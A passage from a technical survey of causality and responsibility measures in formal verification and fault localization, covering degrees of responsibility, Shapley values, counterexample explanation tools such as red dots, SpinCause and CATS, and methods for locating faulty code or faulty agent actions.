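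An engineer who finds many low responsibility values can check whether the specification should have demanded one grant per request, or whether the design contains grants it doesn't need. But low values can be desirable in a system that must survive breakdowns, where a state with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure. A designer might require that no state exceed 1/3, so that each has at least two backups. A value of 1/100 would suggest that the system has more backups than it needs.

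These models are simpler than the stone-throwing model because the value in one state does not determine the value in another. If only the first grant should count, the engineer has to add variables that record which grant came first, much as the stone-throwing model needs variables that record whose stone hit the bottle.

### The cost of an exact value

Finding $k$ exactly is hard. For binary variables, Chockler and colleagues prove that the task is complete for the class $FP^{NP[\log n]}$. The notation describes a binary search, in which we ask whether the responsibility is at least some threshold, such as 1/2 or 1/16, and narrow the range with each answer. A thousand variables need only about ten questions, but each question is an NP problem, like checking a cause. When variables can take more than two values, the questions are in the harder class $\Sigma_2^P$.

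The exact value is usually unnecessary. Trying every set of at most two other changes is enough to determine whether a state's responsibility is at least 1/3. With 1,000 variables, there are about half a million such sets, compared with $2^{999}$ without a threshold, and testing each takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. In general, a threshold of $1/k$ limits the number of sets to the order of $n^{k-1}$ and the total running time to the order of $n^k$, which Chockler and colleagues consider feasible when $k$ is 2 or 3. This method does not distinguish between values below the threshold, so with a threshold of 1/3, a state with responsibility 1/4 gets the same result as one with responsibility 0.

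Responsibility can also be computed quickly and exactly for formulas in which each variable appears only once. Giving each occurrence its own variable puts any formula into this form, but can change the answers. For example, when every variable is true, $p$ has responsibility 1 for $(p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge r)$. If $p$ is split into two copies, each copy has responsibility 1/2. The split version is the better model if the value of $p$ comes from two processes that can fail independently.

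### Choosing which inputs of a circuit to refine

Symbolic trajectory evaluation is a way of checking circuits too large for an exhaustive search. It simulates the circuit with three values: 0, 1 and X (unknown). An engineer leaves most inputs at X to save memory. If the output she is checking is also X, she has left too many inputs unknown and must give some of them symbolic variables, which represent both 0 and 1 at once. Choosing those inputs by hand takes time and requires detailed knowledge of the circuit.

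*New Approaches to Model Checking and to 3-Valued Abstraction and Refinement* (Yadgar, 2010) presents RespSTE, an automatic method that Yadgar developed with Chockler and Orna Grumberg. It treats "this input is X" (unknown) as a possible cause of "the output is X" and estimates the responsibility of each unknown input. It then gives symbolic variables to the inputs with the highest responsibility and simulates again. In one test, the result for an assertion about a memory module was unknown. RespSTE made the eight bits of a single stored tag symbolic, and the next simulation found a counterexample in which that tag already matched the one being written.

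The changes have different weights here. An unknown input has weight 2 and a symbolic input has weight 1, because a symbolic input can already take either value. The degree of responsibility becomes $w/(k+w)$, where $w$ is the input's weight and $k$ is the smallest total weight of the other changes.

RespSTE only approximates this number, in time quadratic in the size of the circuit. Yadgar's example is a multiplexer, a switch whose control signal selects one of two data inputs. When all three are unknown, the approximation gives the control 1/2 and each data input 1/3. This is the desired order, because fixing the control usually helps more. The exact definition would give all three 1/2, because each starts to matter after just one other input is fixed. For a data input, that other input is the control, and for the control, it is one of the data inputs. The approximation gives the data inputs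 a lower value because it counts the control twice when it assesses them. The preference for control signals therefore comes from the approximation, so RespSTE's success is only indirect evidence for the exact definition.

Yadgar compared RespSTE with autoSTE, an earlier automatic method, on two designs:

| Assertion | RespSTE, seconds | autoSTE, seconds | Variables added by RespSTE | Variables added by autoSTE |
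|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Memory 2 | 5 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Memory 3 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 13 |
| Calculator 1 | 32 | 87 | 5 | 2 |
| Calculator 2 | 25 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Calculator 3 | 43 | 220 | 8 | 8 |
| Calculator 4 | 27 | 494 | 16 | 16 |

RespSTE was faster in all seven cases, typically by a factor of about four and once by a factor of 18. But in five of them both methods added the same number of variables, so adding fewer variables cannot fully explain the difference in speed. Yadgar points out that autoSTE works inside the simulator's own data structures and slows the simulator down. Chockler later described RespSTE as better than manual refinement, but these timings compare it only with autoSTE.

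### Dividing one outcome among its causes

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where its purpose is to divide a jointly earned surplus fairly. Let $g(C)$ be what a group $C$ of players can achieve together. The players join one at a time, and we credit each with the amount by which $g$ rises on their arrival. Player $i$'s Shapley value is the average of this credit over all $n!$ orders of arrival:

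$$Sh(i) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl( g(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - g(B_\pi) \bigr)$$

$B_\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

For the election, let $g(C) = 1$ if Mr. B still wins when the voters in $C$ vote as they did and everybody else votes for Mr. G, and $g(C) = 0$ otherwise. If the vote was 11–0, the sixth voter to arrive makes Mr. B win and gets the credit. Each of the 11 is sixth in 1/11 of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. If the vote was 6–5, Mr. B needs all six of his voters, and the last of them to arrive gets the credit, so each has a value of 1/6. The other five voters never change the result, so each has a value of 0.

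| | Responsibility at 11–0 | Responsibility at 6–5 | Shapley value at 11–0 | Shapley value at 6–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each winning voter | 1/6 | 1 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| All winning voters together | 11/6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values always add up to the whole effect. In voting theory, the Shapley value is called the Shapley-Shubik index. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) cites a proof that it is the only index that satisfies four conditions: the values sum to 1, interchangeable voters get equal values, voters who never affect the outcome get 0, and the values of combined games meet a technical condition on how they relate.

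The degree of responsibility is suited to measuring how close an event came to deciding the outcome alone. When one outcome has to be divided, such as a bill for damages, the Shapley value is the better choice because its shares add up to the total. However, these shares can hide how many changes it would take to prevent the outcome, which is what an engineer most wants to know. Lightning and the match get 1/2 each in both the dry forest and the wet one, although preventing the fire takes two changes in the dry forest and only one in the wet.

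Comparing shares between cases is also risky. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses Shapley values to measure responsibility in games, but presents them only as a way to compare players within a single game. On that reading, the drop from 1/6 to 1/11 between the two elections means less than the voters' equal shares within each election.

### Shapley values for the states of a system

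In verification, the players can be the states of a transition system, the graph of states and arrows that a model checker searches. Several arrows may leave a state, so we let one side choose which to follow at the states in $C$ and an opponent choose at all the others. We set $g(C) = 1$ if the first side can force the system to meet its specification. The resulting Shapley value, which Baier and colleagues call the importance value in their 2021 survey, measures how much the choices at a state matter for the system as a whole.

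To explain one particular failure, *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) bases the game on a counterexample. At each state on the failing run, the player must follow the arrow that the run took, unless the state belongs to $C$. In the paper's example, a run passes through states $s_0$, $s_2$ and $s_4$ and then reaches an error. Freeing $s_4$ does not help, because the error is inevitable by then. Freeing $s_2$ lets the player return to $s_0$ by another route and loop forever without reaching the error.

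The analyst must also decide how states off the run behave. The optimistic assumption is that they help to meet the specification, in which case only states on the run can have positive responsibility. The pessimistic assumption is that they work against it. If the specification only requires the system to avoid bad states, or to reach a good one, the optimistic values can be computed in polynomial time, but computing the pessimistic ones is complete for #P, a class of problems that require counting all solutions instead of finding one. Baier, Klatt and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that uses gradual refinement to find which states have any responsibility. It was faster by several orders of magnitude on large models with few responsible states. They combined it with a grouping of states to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

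The choice of $g$ matters as much as the averaging. In one version in the 2021 survey, $g$ indicates whether a group could have prevented the outcome. Suzy and Billy then get 1/2 each, because only the two together could have saved the bottle. The survey presents this as attractive because both children did the same thing with the same information. This is a reasonable way to judge people, but for the shop with two copies of an outdated refund page, it would give equal shares to the copy the agent read and the copy it never saw.

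### Are all changes equal?

Baier and colleagues mainly object that the degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set of further changes, and not on how many such sets exist. In an invented example, a tank overflows after seven parts fail: two valves, an alarm and the alarm's four sensors. The tank would not have overflowed if both valves had worked, or if the alarm and at least two of its sensors had.

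| Part | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Each valve | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Alarm | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Each sensor | 1/3 | 0.07 |

Repairing a valve makes a difference only if the other valve is repaired too. Repairing the alarm makes a difference only if two sensors are also repaired, but any of six pairs will do. The valves therefore rank first by degree of responsibility, and the alarm ranks first by Shapley value. The degree of responsibility also ranks the alarm level with each sensor, although the second way of saving the tank requires the alarm and doesn't require any particular sensor. Baier, Klatt and colleagues note a more extreme case, in which a state with one suitable set of three others has a higher degree of responsibility than a state with hundreds of suitable sets of four.

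The objection is weaker if the aim is to make as few repairs as possible. Repairing two valves would have saved the tank, whereas the fix that includes the alarm takes three repairs. An engineer who started with the part that has the highest Shapley value would make more repairs than necessary.

Another objection to counting changes is that some are more difficult or less likely than others. Replacing a sensor may take a minute, while replacing a valve may take a week. The weighted formula can account for this, but someone has to choose the weights, and RespSTE's weights of 2 and 1 rest on a judgment about which changes are easier. A high degree of responsibility also doesn't mean that the outcome was likely to depend on the cause. Yadgar notes that the two are in general unconnected, because the degree counts changes from what actually happened, while a probability takes into account everything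 that could have happened. The Shapley value has a similar weakness, since it gives every order of arrival the same weight, however unlikely some of the resulting combinations may be.

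## Marking the causes on a single failing trace

Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values rank the causes of a failure. An engineer who opens a counterexample with thousands of values usually just needs to see the few that broke the specification. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) uses the Halpern-Pearl definition to find those values and marks each with a red dot. The dots became a feature of RuleBase PE, IBM's formal verification platform.

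### Red dots

We can picture the trace as a table with a row for each signal and a column for each clock cycle. Each cell is a variable, and the effect is the formula's failure on the trace. As in the redundant-grants example, no equations link the cells, so changing one does not change the others.

On a finite trace, a formula can be true (every continuation satisfies it), false (every continuation violates it) or unknown. The analysis covers only the first failure, which is the shortest prefix of the trace on which the formula is false, because Beer and colleagues found that users care most about this failure.

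A cell has a *bottom value* if it is 0 where the formula needs the signal to be 1, or 1 where the formula needs it to be 0. If a signal appears in the formula in both ways, either value counts. A cell is *critical* if flipping it alone changes the formula from false to true or unknown. A bottom-valued cell is then a cause if there is a set $A$ of other bottom-valued cells such that

- the formula is still false after we flip every cell in $A$, and
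- the suspected cell is critical in the altered trace.

The set $A$ is the contingency, and it can be empty.

Beer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about hardware transactions. After a transaction ends, a new one must not start until the old one's status has arrived and the READY signal is on:

$$G\bigl((\neg \mathit{START} \wedge \neg \mathit{STATUS\_VALID} \wedge \mathit{END}) \rightarrow X[\neg \mathit{START}\; U\; (\mathit{STATUS\_VALID} \wedge \mathit{READY})]\bigr)$$

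Here is a short invented trace that violates the rule, with a • for each red dot:

| Signal | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0 • | 0 | 0 | 1 • |
| END | 1 • | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STATUS_VALID | 0 • | 0 • | 1 | 0 • |
| READY | 0 | 1 | 0 • | 0 • |

A transaction ends at cycle 1, so START has to stay at 0 until STATUS_VALID and READY are 1 in the same cycle. READY is 1 at cycle 2 and STATUS_VALID is 1 at cycle 3, but they are never both 1 in the same cycle, and a new transaction starts at cycle 4.

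Six of the dots mark causes that need no contingency. If START had been 0 at cycle 4, the formula's value would still be unknown. If STATUS_VALID had been 1 at cycle 2, or READY at cycle 3, the two signals would have coincided in time. Flipping any of the three marked cells at cycle 1 would have removed the obligation to wait. For the remaining two dots, on STATUS_VALID and READY at cycle 4, flipping one doesn't prevent the failure unless we flip the other first.

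START gets no dot at cycle 2, because setting it to 1 there would only make the violation happen earlier. Signals that do not appear in the formula never get a dot, which rules out most of the table on a real trace.

Suppose a formula requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be true and all three are false. The red dots mark all three values. A tool could instead show the engineer one smallest set of values that is enough to violate the formula. Each false value is enough by itself, so this tool would show only one and hide the other two problems.

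### A faster approximation

Computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete, and the user is waiting for the trace to appear. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximation that works down through the formula, after rewriting it so that "not" applies only to single signals:

- For a single signal, mark the cell if it has the wrong value.
- For "A and B", mark the causes of whichever parts fail.
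- For "A or B", mark the causes of both parts if both fail, and otherwise nothing.
- For "always A", go to the first cycle where A fails and mark the causes there.
- For "A until B", mark why B fails at each cycle for as long as A holds. At the first cycle where A fails as well, mark the causes of both failures and stop.

On the trace above, the procedure produces exactly the eight dots in the table. In theory, its running time is linear in the length of the formula and in the length of the trace. The procedure never misses a cause, but it can mark cells that are not causes.

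This happens with the formula $a\;U\;(b\;U\;c)$ on a trace where $a$ is true at cycle 1 and everything else is false. The procedure marks $b$ at cycle 1, although the value of $b$ at that cycle never makes the difference. Making $b$ true there could help only if $b$ or $c$ were also true at cycle 2, and either of those changes would already keep the formula from failing, because $a$ holds at cycle 1.

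Beer and colleagues write that the approximation is accurate for the majority of real examples. Chockler, who helped to develop the method, later put it more strongly and wrote that it fails only on contrived ones. The published evidence is three formulas based on real specifications, and the approximation was exact for all of them. The running times, in seconds, were:

| Formula | Short trace | 1,000 cycles | 5,000 cycles |
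|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on six signals that must always hold | under 1 | under 2 | under 2 |
| Whenever P1 is active, P2 is eventually active | under 1 | under 2 | 20 |
| The transaction rule | under 1 | 70 | not given |

Beer and colleagues call the running time negligible, which is fair for short traces, but seventy seconds is a long time to wait for a display. For the second formula, a trace five times as long took at least ten times as long to process, so the program did not quite scale as the theory predicts.

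RuleBase PE computes the dots automatically for every counterexample, whichever of its search engines produced it. Beer and colleagues report that users rely on the dots and understand failures substantially faster with them, but give no measurement of the speedup.

### What the dots leave out

The method needs only the trace and the formula, so it works with any model checker and with traces from simulation, regardless of the system's size. But the trace and the formula don't describe how the signals produce one another. In the example, the dots show that START rose too early but not why the circuit raised it.

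Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012), in *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, object that the method can mark causes that are already obvious from the rule being checked. Suppose the rule is that a railway crossing must never contain a car and a train at the same time. On a failing trace, the dots mark "car on crossing" and "train on crossing", which are both causes of the violation but are already mentioned in the rule.

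The same would happen with the wrong refund. If the formula forbids refunds outside the shop's current limit, the dots mark the payment and the fact that the order was too old. The outdated help page gets no dot, because the formula does not mention it. Rule checkers for agent logs also have this limitation. The dots show where the trace violates the specification, which is useful when the formula is complicated. Finding out why the system behaved as it did requires some knowledge of its other possible runs.

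### Comparing good and bad traces

Leitner-Fischer and Leue get that knowledge from the model checker. As the checker searches the system's states, their tool SpinCause collects the traces that reach a hazard and those that don't, and identifies the events that distinguish them.

In Leitner-Fischer and Leue's model of the crossing, this trace is bad: a train approaches, a car approaches, the gate fails, the car enters the crossing, and the train enters the crossing. If the car leaves before the train enters, the trace is good. A cause must therefore specify the order of events and that some event did not happen. They write causes in event order logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with an operator for "$a$ happens before $b$" and others for "$c$ does not happen during this interval".

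They adapt the Halpern-Pearl conditions as follows. A combination of events is a cause of the hazard if

- at least one bad trace contains it,
- at least one good trace does not,
- every trace that contains it is bad, whatever else happens, and
- no smaller part of it meets these conditions.

The five events in the bad trace fail the third condition because the good trace contains them in the same order. When this happens, SpinCause looks for the extra event that prevented the hazard and adds its absence to the cause, in this case "the car does not leave between entering the crossing and the train's arrival". A final test compares bad traces that have the same events in different orders. If the hazard occurs either way, the order is not part of the cause. For instance, the order in which the train and the car approach does not matter.

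SpinCause found two causes of the hazard at the crossing. Either the gate fails, or it works but closes while the car is on the tracks and cannot get off. Leitner-Fischer and Leue also tested an airbag controller whose architecture came from the supplier TRW Automotive. The hazard there was the airbag firing without a crash.

| | Railway crossing | Airbag controller |
|---|---|---|
| States | 133 | 155,464 |
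| Transitions | 237 | 697,081 |
| Bad traces | 47 | 20,300 |
| Causes found | 2 | 5 |
| Model checking alone | 0.01 s, 16 MB | 0.96 s, 26 MB |
| With causality checking | 0.13 s, 17 MB | 195 s, 3,523 MB |

Nobody could read 20,300 traces, so reducing them to five causes helps. One cause is a single fault that fires the airbag by itself. Another is two components getting stuck, which is dangerous only if it happens in a particular order. A plain list of faults would not show that order.

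The analysis took about 200 times as long as model checking alone and used 137 times the memory. These figures are for breadth-first search, which finds short traces first and can discard any later bad trace that only adds events to a known cause. Depth-first search took 598 seconds and nearly 28 GB. SpinCause also cannot skip runs that differ only in the order of independent events, which is a standard shortcut in model checking.

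The result describes every way the model can reach the hazard, so after an accident, an engineer would still have to check which of the five causes matches the record. The method also covers only hazards that a finite trace can show, so it cannot explain why a request is never granted.

### Violations that only two traces can show

Some rules are about how runs compare with each other. A common security rule says that an outsider must not be able to learn secret inputs from public outputs, so two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. No single run can violate this. A shop's rule that customers with identical orders get identical decisions, however angry they are, has the same form. HyperLTL extends temporal logic with variables for whole traces, which makes it possible to write such rules:

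$$\forall \pi\, \forall \pi'\; \bigl(G(\mathit{in}_\pi \leftrightarrow \mathit{in}_{\pi'}) \rightarrow G(\mathit{out}_\pi \leftrightarrow \mathit{out}_{\pi'})\bigr)$$

A counterexample to this formula is a pair of traces. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, use a small system that produces the following pair when it receives no public input:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 onward |
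|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, secret input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 1, public output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 2, secret input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2, public output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The public outputs differ at position 2. An earlier tool, HyperVis, highlights only those two outputs, because the secret input does not appear in the formula. Coenen and colleagues also use the model of the system and look for causes among its inputs.

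Suppose we remove the secret input at position 1 of run 2. The outputs at position 2 now agree, but the secret input at position 2, which had no effect in the actual run, now switches off the public output at position 3, so the rule is still violated. This is Suzy and Billy's situation, with the second input as the backup. The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition resolves it in the same way, by letting us hold the output at position 3 at its actual value of 1. The runs then agree everywhere, so the first secret input alone is a cause. Without this step, we would blame both inputs.

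Holding an output fixed is more complicated here than in the bottle example because the system has to keep running afterward. Coenen and colleagues build an automaton with one copy of the system for each position in the trace. At any position, the automaton can move to the state that has the actual output and continue by the system's normal rules.

The program was tested on six examples, with counterexamples of size 10 to 72. Finding all the causes took between 55 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds, and the slowest case had 24 causes. The program first narrows the inputs down to candidates and then tries subsets of them, starting with the smallest, so its worst-case running time is exponential. It handles only formulas that begin with "for all traces", not those that begin with "there exists a trace". In most cases it did not need to hold any output fixed, which suggests that preemption was uncommon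 in these examples.

### The most similar run without the cause

Flipping a cell, or fixing an output at a value that breaks the system's rules, can result in a run that the system could never produce. A different approach, which goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, considers only possible alternatives. On this approach, "Without C, E would not have happened" is true if E does not happen in the situations without C that are otherwise most similar to the actual one.

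*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) applies this idea to transition systems. Let $\pi$ be a path that visits a set of states $C$ and later reaches a bad state in $E$. Then $C$ is a cause if some path avoids $C$ and, among the paths that avoid $C$, those closest to $\pi$ all avoid $E$ too.

In their example, a driver goes north on a highway with three exits into a small town. She takes exit B, drives straight east and gets stuck in a traffic jam on access road B, which leads to the next highway. Her directions were north, north, east, and then east all the way. Taking exit A or exit C and then driving straight east would change only one of these directions and avoid the jam, so taking exit B was a cause of getting stuck. She could also have taken another exit and wound through the town to access road B, but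 those routes do not count because they differ from hers in more places.

The verdict depends on how we measure distance. Parreaux and colleagues study three measures:

- The prefix distance treats paths as closer the longer they stay identical from the start.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the labels of two paths differ.
- The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of labels into the other.

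With the prefix distance, all paths that leave the original at the same point are equally close, however they continue, and all of them have to avoid $E$. The Hamming distance also compares the labels after that point, so one extra step near the beginning adds heavily to the distance because it shifts every later label by one place. The Levenshtein distance counts the extra step as a single insertion.

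Parreaux and colleagues prove that checking a cause takes polynomial time under all three measures. The test for red dots is NP-complete, but the two problems differ. Parreaux and colleagues define causes as sets of states that a path visited, while red dots can mark why a complicated temporal formula failed. Someone also has to choose the measure, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one matches an engineer's idea of a similar run.

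### Causes that are patterns in time

Marking individual events works badly for a system that never stops. If a rule requires $p$ to hold eventually and it never does, the value of $p$ at every moment is a cause of the failure, so the exact set of causes is infinite. A better explanation would be that $p$ never held. In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore let the cause be a temporal property of the inputs, while the effect is a property of the outputs.

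They illustrate this with an arbiter, a component that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. A badly designed arbiter grants the resource to each process in turn, whether or not either has requested it. On a trace where the processes happen to make their requests in turn, it appears to work correctly. To test whether "process 1 makes a request" caused "process 1 gets a grant", we take the closest sequence of inputs in which process 1 never makes a request, keep process 0's requests the same, and run the system on it. The bad arbiter still grants process 1 the resource, so the request was not a cause. A correct arbiter would not grant process 1 the resource on these inputs.

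A property $C$ of the inputs is a cause of an effect $E$ if both hold on the actual trace, if $E$ can be avoided on every closest input sequence that violates $C$ (with some outputs held at their actual values where necessary), and if no narrower property meets these two conditions. For some properties, no violating sequence is closest. A sequence violates "process 1 makes requests forever" if the requests stop at some point, but a sequence where they stop one request later is always closer to the original. Coenen and colleagues handle this by treating certain sequences as incomparable.

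They also prove that no property of individual traces can express "$C$ caused $E$ on this trace". If such a property holds for every run of a system, it still holds after we remove some of the runs. A causal claim may not, because the removed runs may be the only ones that avoided $E$. So $C$ can be a cause of $E$ on a trace in one system but not on the same trace in another, and checking a cause always requires comparing runs.

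*Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues) turned the theory into a tool called CATS. One of its test cases is an arbiter that favors process 0. Process 0 makes a request at every step and process 1 at every odd step, but process 1 never gets a grant. CATS rejects "process 0 always makes requests" as the cause and confirms "process 0 makes requests at every odd step", since process 0's requests at even steps don't affect the outcome. Event order logic could not express this cause, because it can describe the order of events but not the steps at which they occur.

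CATS took between 0.3 and 9.7 seconds on each of twelve handmade examples. Beutner and colleagues also generated 2,040 random questions about 204 small systems built from the specifications of a synthesis competition, and CATS answered the vast majority in under 10 seconds. Many random candidates fail an early condition, which ends the check quickly, so checking a plausible cause would probably take longer than checking a typical random one.

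CATS lets users decide whether to hold outputs at their actual values. Doing so handles preemption well in small examples but can mislead in larger models, because the construction assumes that each state has a unique combination of outputs. Real systems rarely satisfy this assumption, and Beutner and colleagues found that in many cases the construction then gave unintuitive results and hid causes.

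CATS requires the user to propose a cause, or at least a formula with gaps to fill in. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel et al., 2024) removed this requirement with an algorithm that constructs the cause from the system, the trace and the effect. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) extended this line of work to real-time systems, where a failure can depend on how long a delay lasts as well as on the order of events.

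## Locating faulty code by comparing and changing runs

A cause such as "process 0 makes requests at every odd step" describes the inputs behind a failure, but a programmer has to find the line of code to edit. Methods for finding that line differ in how much they interfere with the program. Some only record which lines ran, some look for a similar run that passed, and the most demanding change something and run the program again.

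A small program from Groce's *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* is convenient for comparing these methods. It is meant to find the smallest and largest of three numbers, but it has a fault on line 8.

```
 1  least = a
 2  most = a
 3  if most < b:
 4      most = b
 5  if most < c:
 6      most = c
 7  if least > b:
 8      most = b        (should be: least = b)
 9  if least > c:
10      least = c
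11  check that least <= most
```

The check on line 11 is the specification. It fails whenever b is smaller than both a and c.

### Counting which lines run

Spectrum-based fault localization runs a set of tests, records which lines each test executes, and gives every line a suspiciousness score. The Ochiai formula is a common choice:

$$\text{score} = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{(n_{cf}+n_{uf})(n_{cf}+n_{cs})}}$$

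Here $n_{cf}$ is the number of failing runs that execute the line, $n_{uf}$ the number of failing runs that skip it, and $n_{cs}$ the number of passing runs that execute it. A line that runs in every failing run and in no passing run scores 1.

These are the results for the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3:

| a, b, c | Line 6 | Line 8 | Line 10 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | runs | – | – | passes |
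| 1, 3, 2 | – | – | – | passes |
| 2, 1, 3 | runs | runs | – | fails |
| 2, 3, 1 | – | – | runs | passes |
| 3, 1, 2 | – | runs | runs | fails |
| 3, 2, 1 | – | runs | runs | passes |
| **Ochiai score** | 1/√(2×2) = 0.50 | 2/√(2×3) = 0.82 | 1/√(2×3) = 0.41 | |

The faulty line ranks first. Its score is below 1 because of the last run, where line 8 sets the largest number to 2 instead of 3 but the check passes.

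Suppose the program has a twelfth line that prints an error message when the check fails. This line runs in both failing runs and in no passing run, so it scores 1 and ranks above the fault, although deleting it would only hide the message. The formula measures how closely a line accompanies failure, and a consequence of the fault can accompany failure more closely than the fault itself does. Chockler's *Actual causality, responsibility, explanations, and fairness* illustrates the danger with the rumor that 5G causes COVID-19.

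The method needs little computation because each test runs only once. It assumes that every run executes lines from the same fixed list, and that the tests include both passing and failing runs that take different paths.

### Ranking an agent's actions

An agent's run has no fixed list of lines, so someone has to construct one before counting. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, do this with a language model in their tool FAMAS, which diagnoses systems of several cooperating agents. FAMAS reruns the failed task 20 times from the start. The language model then turns each log into a list of entries, each with an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups entries that mean the same thing. Each group plays the part of a line of code. The score is

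$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right)(1+\beta)(1+\gamma)$$

The middle part is the Kulczynski2 formula, a relative of Ochiai. The other terms adjust it for agents:

- $\beta$ is the action's share of everything its agent does.
- $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears.
- $\alpha = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} f$, where $f$ is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run and $\lambda$ is 0.9.

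In addition, an action that occurs $f$ times in a run adds $\lambda^{f-1}$ to the counts instead of 1. The purpose of $\alpha$ is to catch agents that keep retrying the same bad search. But an action that occurs twice in the failed run has an $\alpha$ of about 7.6, compared with 1 for an action that occurs once, so repetition can outweigh everything learned from the reruns.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the agent and the action responsible. They scored only the top-ranked answer.

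| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reads the log (best prompt in each column) | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o reads the log and the right answer to the task | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Reruns ranked by Ochiai | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

Nearly all of FAMAS's advantage in finding the action comes from 58 long runs, where it was right 41.4% of the time and random choice 4.2%. On the other 126 runs, which have about ten steps at most, FAMAS scored 23.8%, random choice 19.1%, and GPT-4o, when given the right answer to the task, 25.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can conclude little about current models from this comparison. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and about four hours for a long run.

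Another formula, Tarantula, found the right action in only 2.2% of cases. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to tasks on which no rerun succeeded, since Tarantula needs passing runs. FAMAS can still rank actions for such tasks, but without a passing run the second fraction in its formula equals 1 for every action. It then ranks actions only by how often they recur, and an agent may well repeat a harmless action, such as making a plan, in every run.

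Harmless actions can rank first even when the comparison includes passing runs. Suppose the shop from the refund example reruns its case ten times, and the search returns the outdated page in eight runs. The agent pays in seven of those eight and asks a supervisor in the other. The outdated page gets an Ochiai score of 7/√(7×8) = 0.94. The message telling the customer that the money is on its way gets 1, because the agent always sends it after paying and never otherwise.

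### Steps that no passing run contains

A model checker makes it possible to compare a failing run with all the correct runs of a model, rather than with a sample of tests. *From Symptom to Cause* (Ball, Naik and Rajamani, 2003) uses this to look for steps of a failing trace that occur in no correct trace. In its example, a program must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. The program acquires the lock, releases it on one branch but not on the other, and then tries to acquire it again. The correct trace takes the branch with the release, so the step that occurs only in the failing trace is the one into the branch where the release is missing. The tool then blocks this branch and runs the model checker again, which finds a second missing release further down.

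Ball and colleagues built the method into SLAM, Microsoft's model checker for C programs, and checked 30 Windows device drivers against two rules. SLAM found 15 failing traces in eight drivers. The method located the cause precisely in 11 of the traces, reducing them from 44–248 steps to 1–7.

In three of the other four cases, every step of the failing trace also occurred in some correct trace. The same thing happens in the program with three numbers, where the inputs 3, 1, 2 fail and the inputs 3, 2, 1 pass, but both follow the same path. Comparing variable values as well as steps solves this, but the tool then marks everything from the cause to the end of the trace. The fourth miss came from SLAM's simplified model, which contained a "correct" trace that the real driver could never follow.

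### The closest run that passes

Groce's tool, explain, compares the failing run with a single passing run, which a solver constructs to be as similar as possible to the failing one. The tool first unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of rounds and gives every possible assignment its own variable. Any two runs then assign values to the same variables, and the distance between them is the number of variables whose values differ. The solver minimizes the distance from the failing run over all runs that satisfy the specification.

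For the inputs 3, 1, 2, one of the closest passing runs has c = 0 instead of 2. This changes the value line 6 would use if it ran, the value assigned on line 10, and the final value of `least`. The check passes because 0 is less than 1. Line 8 sets `most` to 1 in both runs, so it isn't among the differences. A reader could notice that the failure went away when b stopped being the smallest number and look for the code that handles that case, but the tool does not identify that code.

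Groce also tried the tool on TCAS, a 173-line component of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Other researchers had made 41 versions of it with planted faults, one of which used "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal". The tool's first explanation of this fault was useless because the solver had changed an input so that the rule being checked no longer applied. Groce added the assumption that the rule applies and ran the tool again. In the second explanation, the first computed value to change was on the faulty line.

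The evaluation scores reports on five of the versions by the share of the program that an ideal reader could skip when searching outward from the reported lines. The raw counterexamples scored between 0.35 and 0.51. With suitable assumptions, and after a further step that discards irrelevant differences, explain scored between 0.88 and 0.93 in four to seven seconds. Without the assumptions, four of the five final reports scored 0, so the good results depend on a person who recognizes an unhelpful explanation and knows what to rule out.

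The method also needs a passing run close to the failing one and a specification good enough to distinguish passing runs from failing ones. Renieris and Reiss instead pick the most similar passing run from an existing set of tests, which avoids the solver but depends heavily on the tests. For one version of TCAS, Groce lists scores for their method ranging from 0 to 0.95.

### Shrinking the difference by experiment

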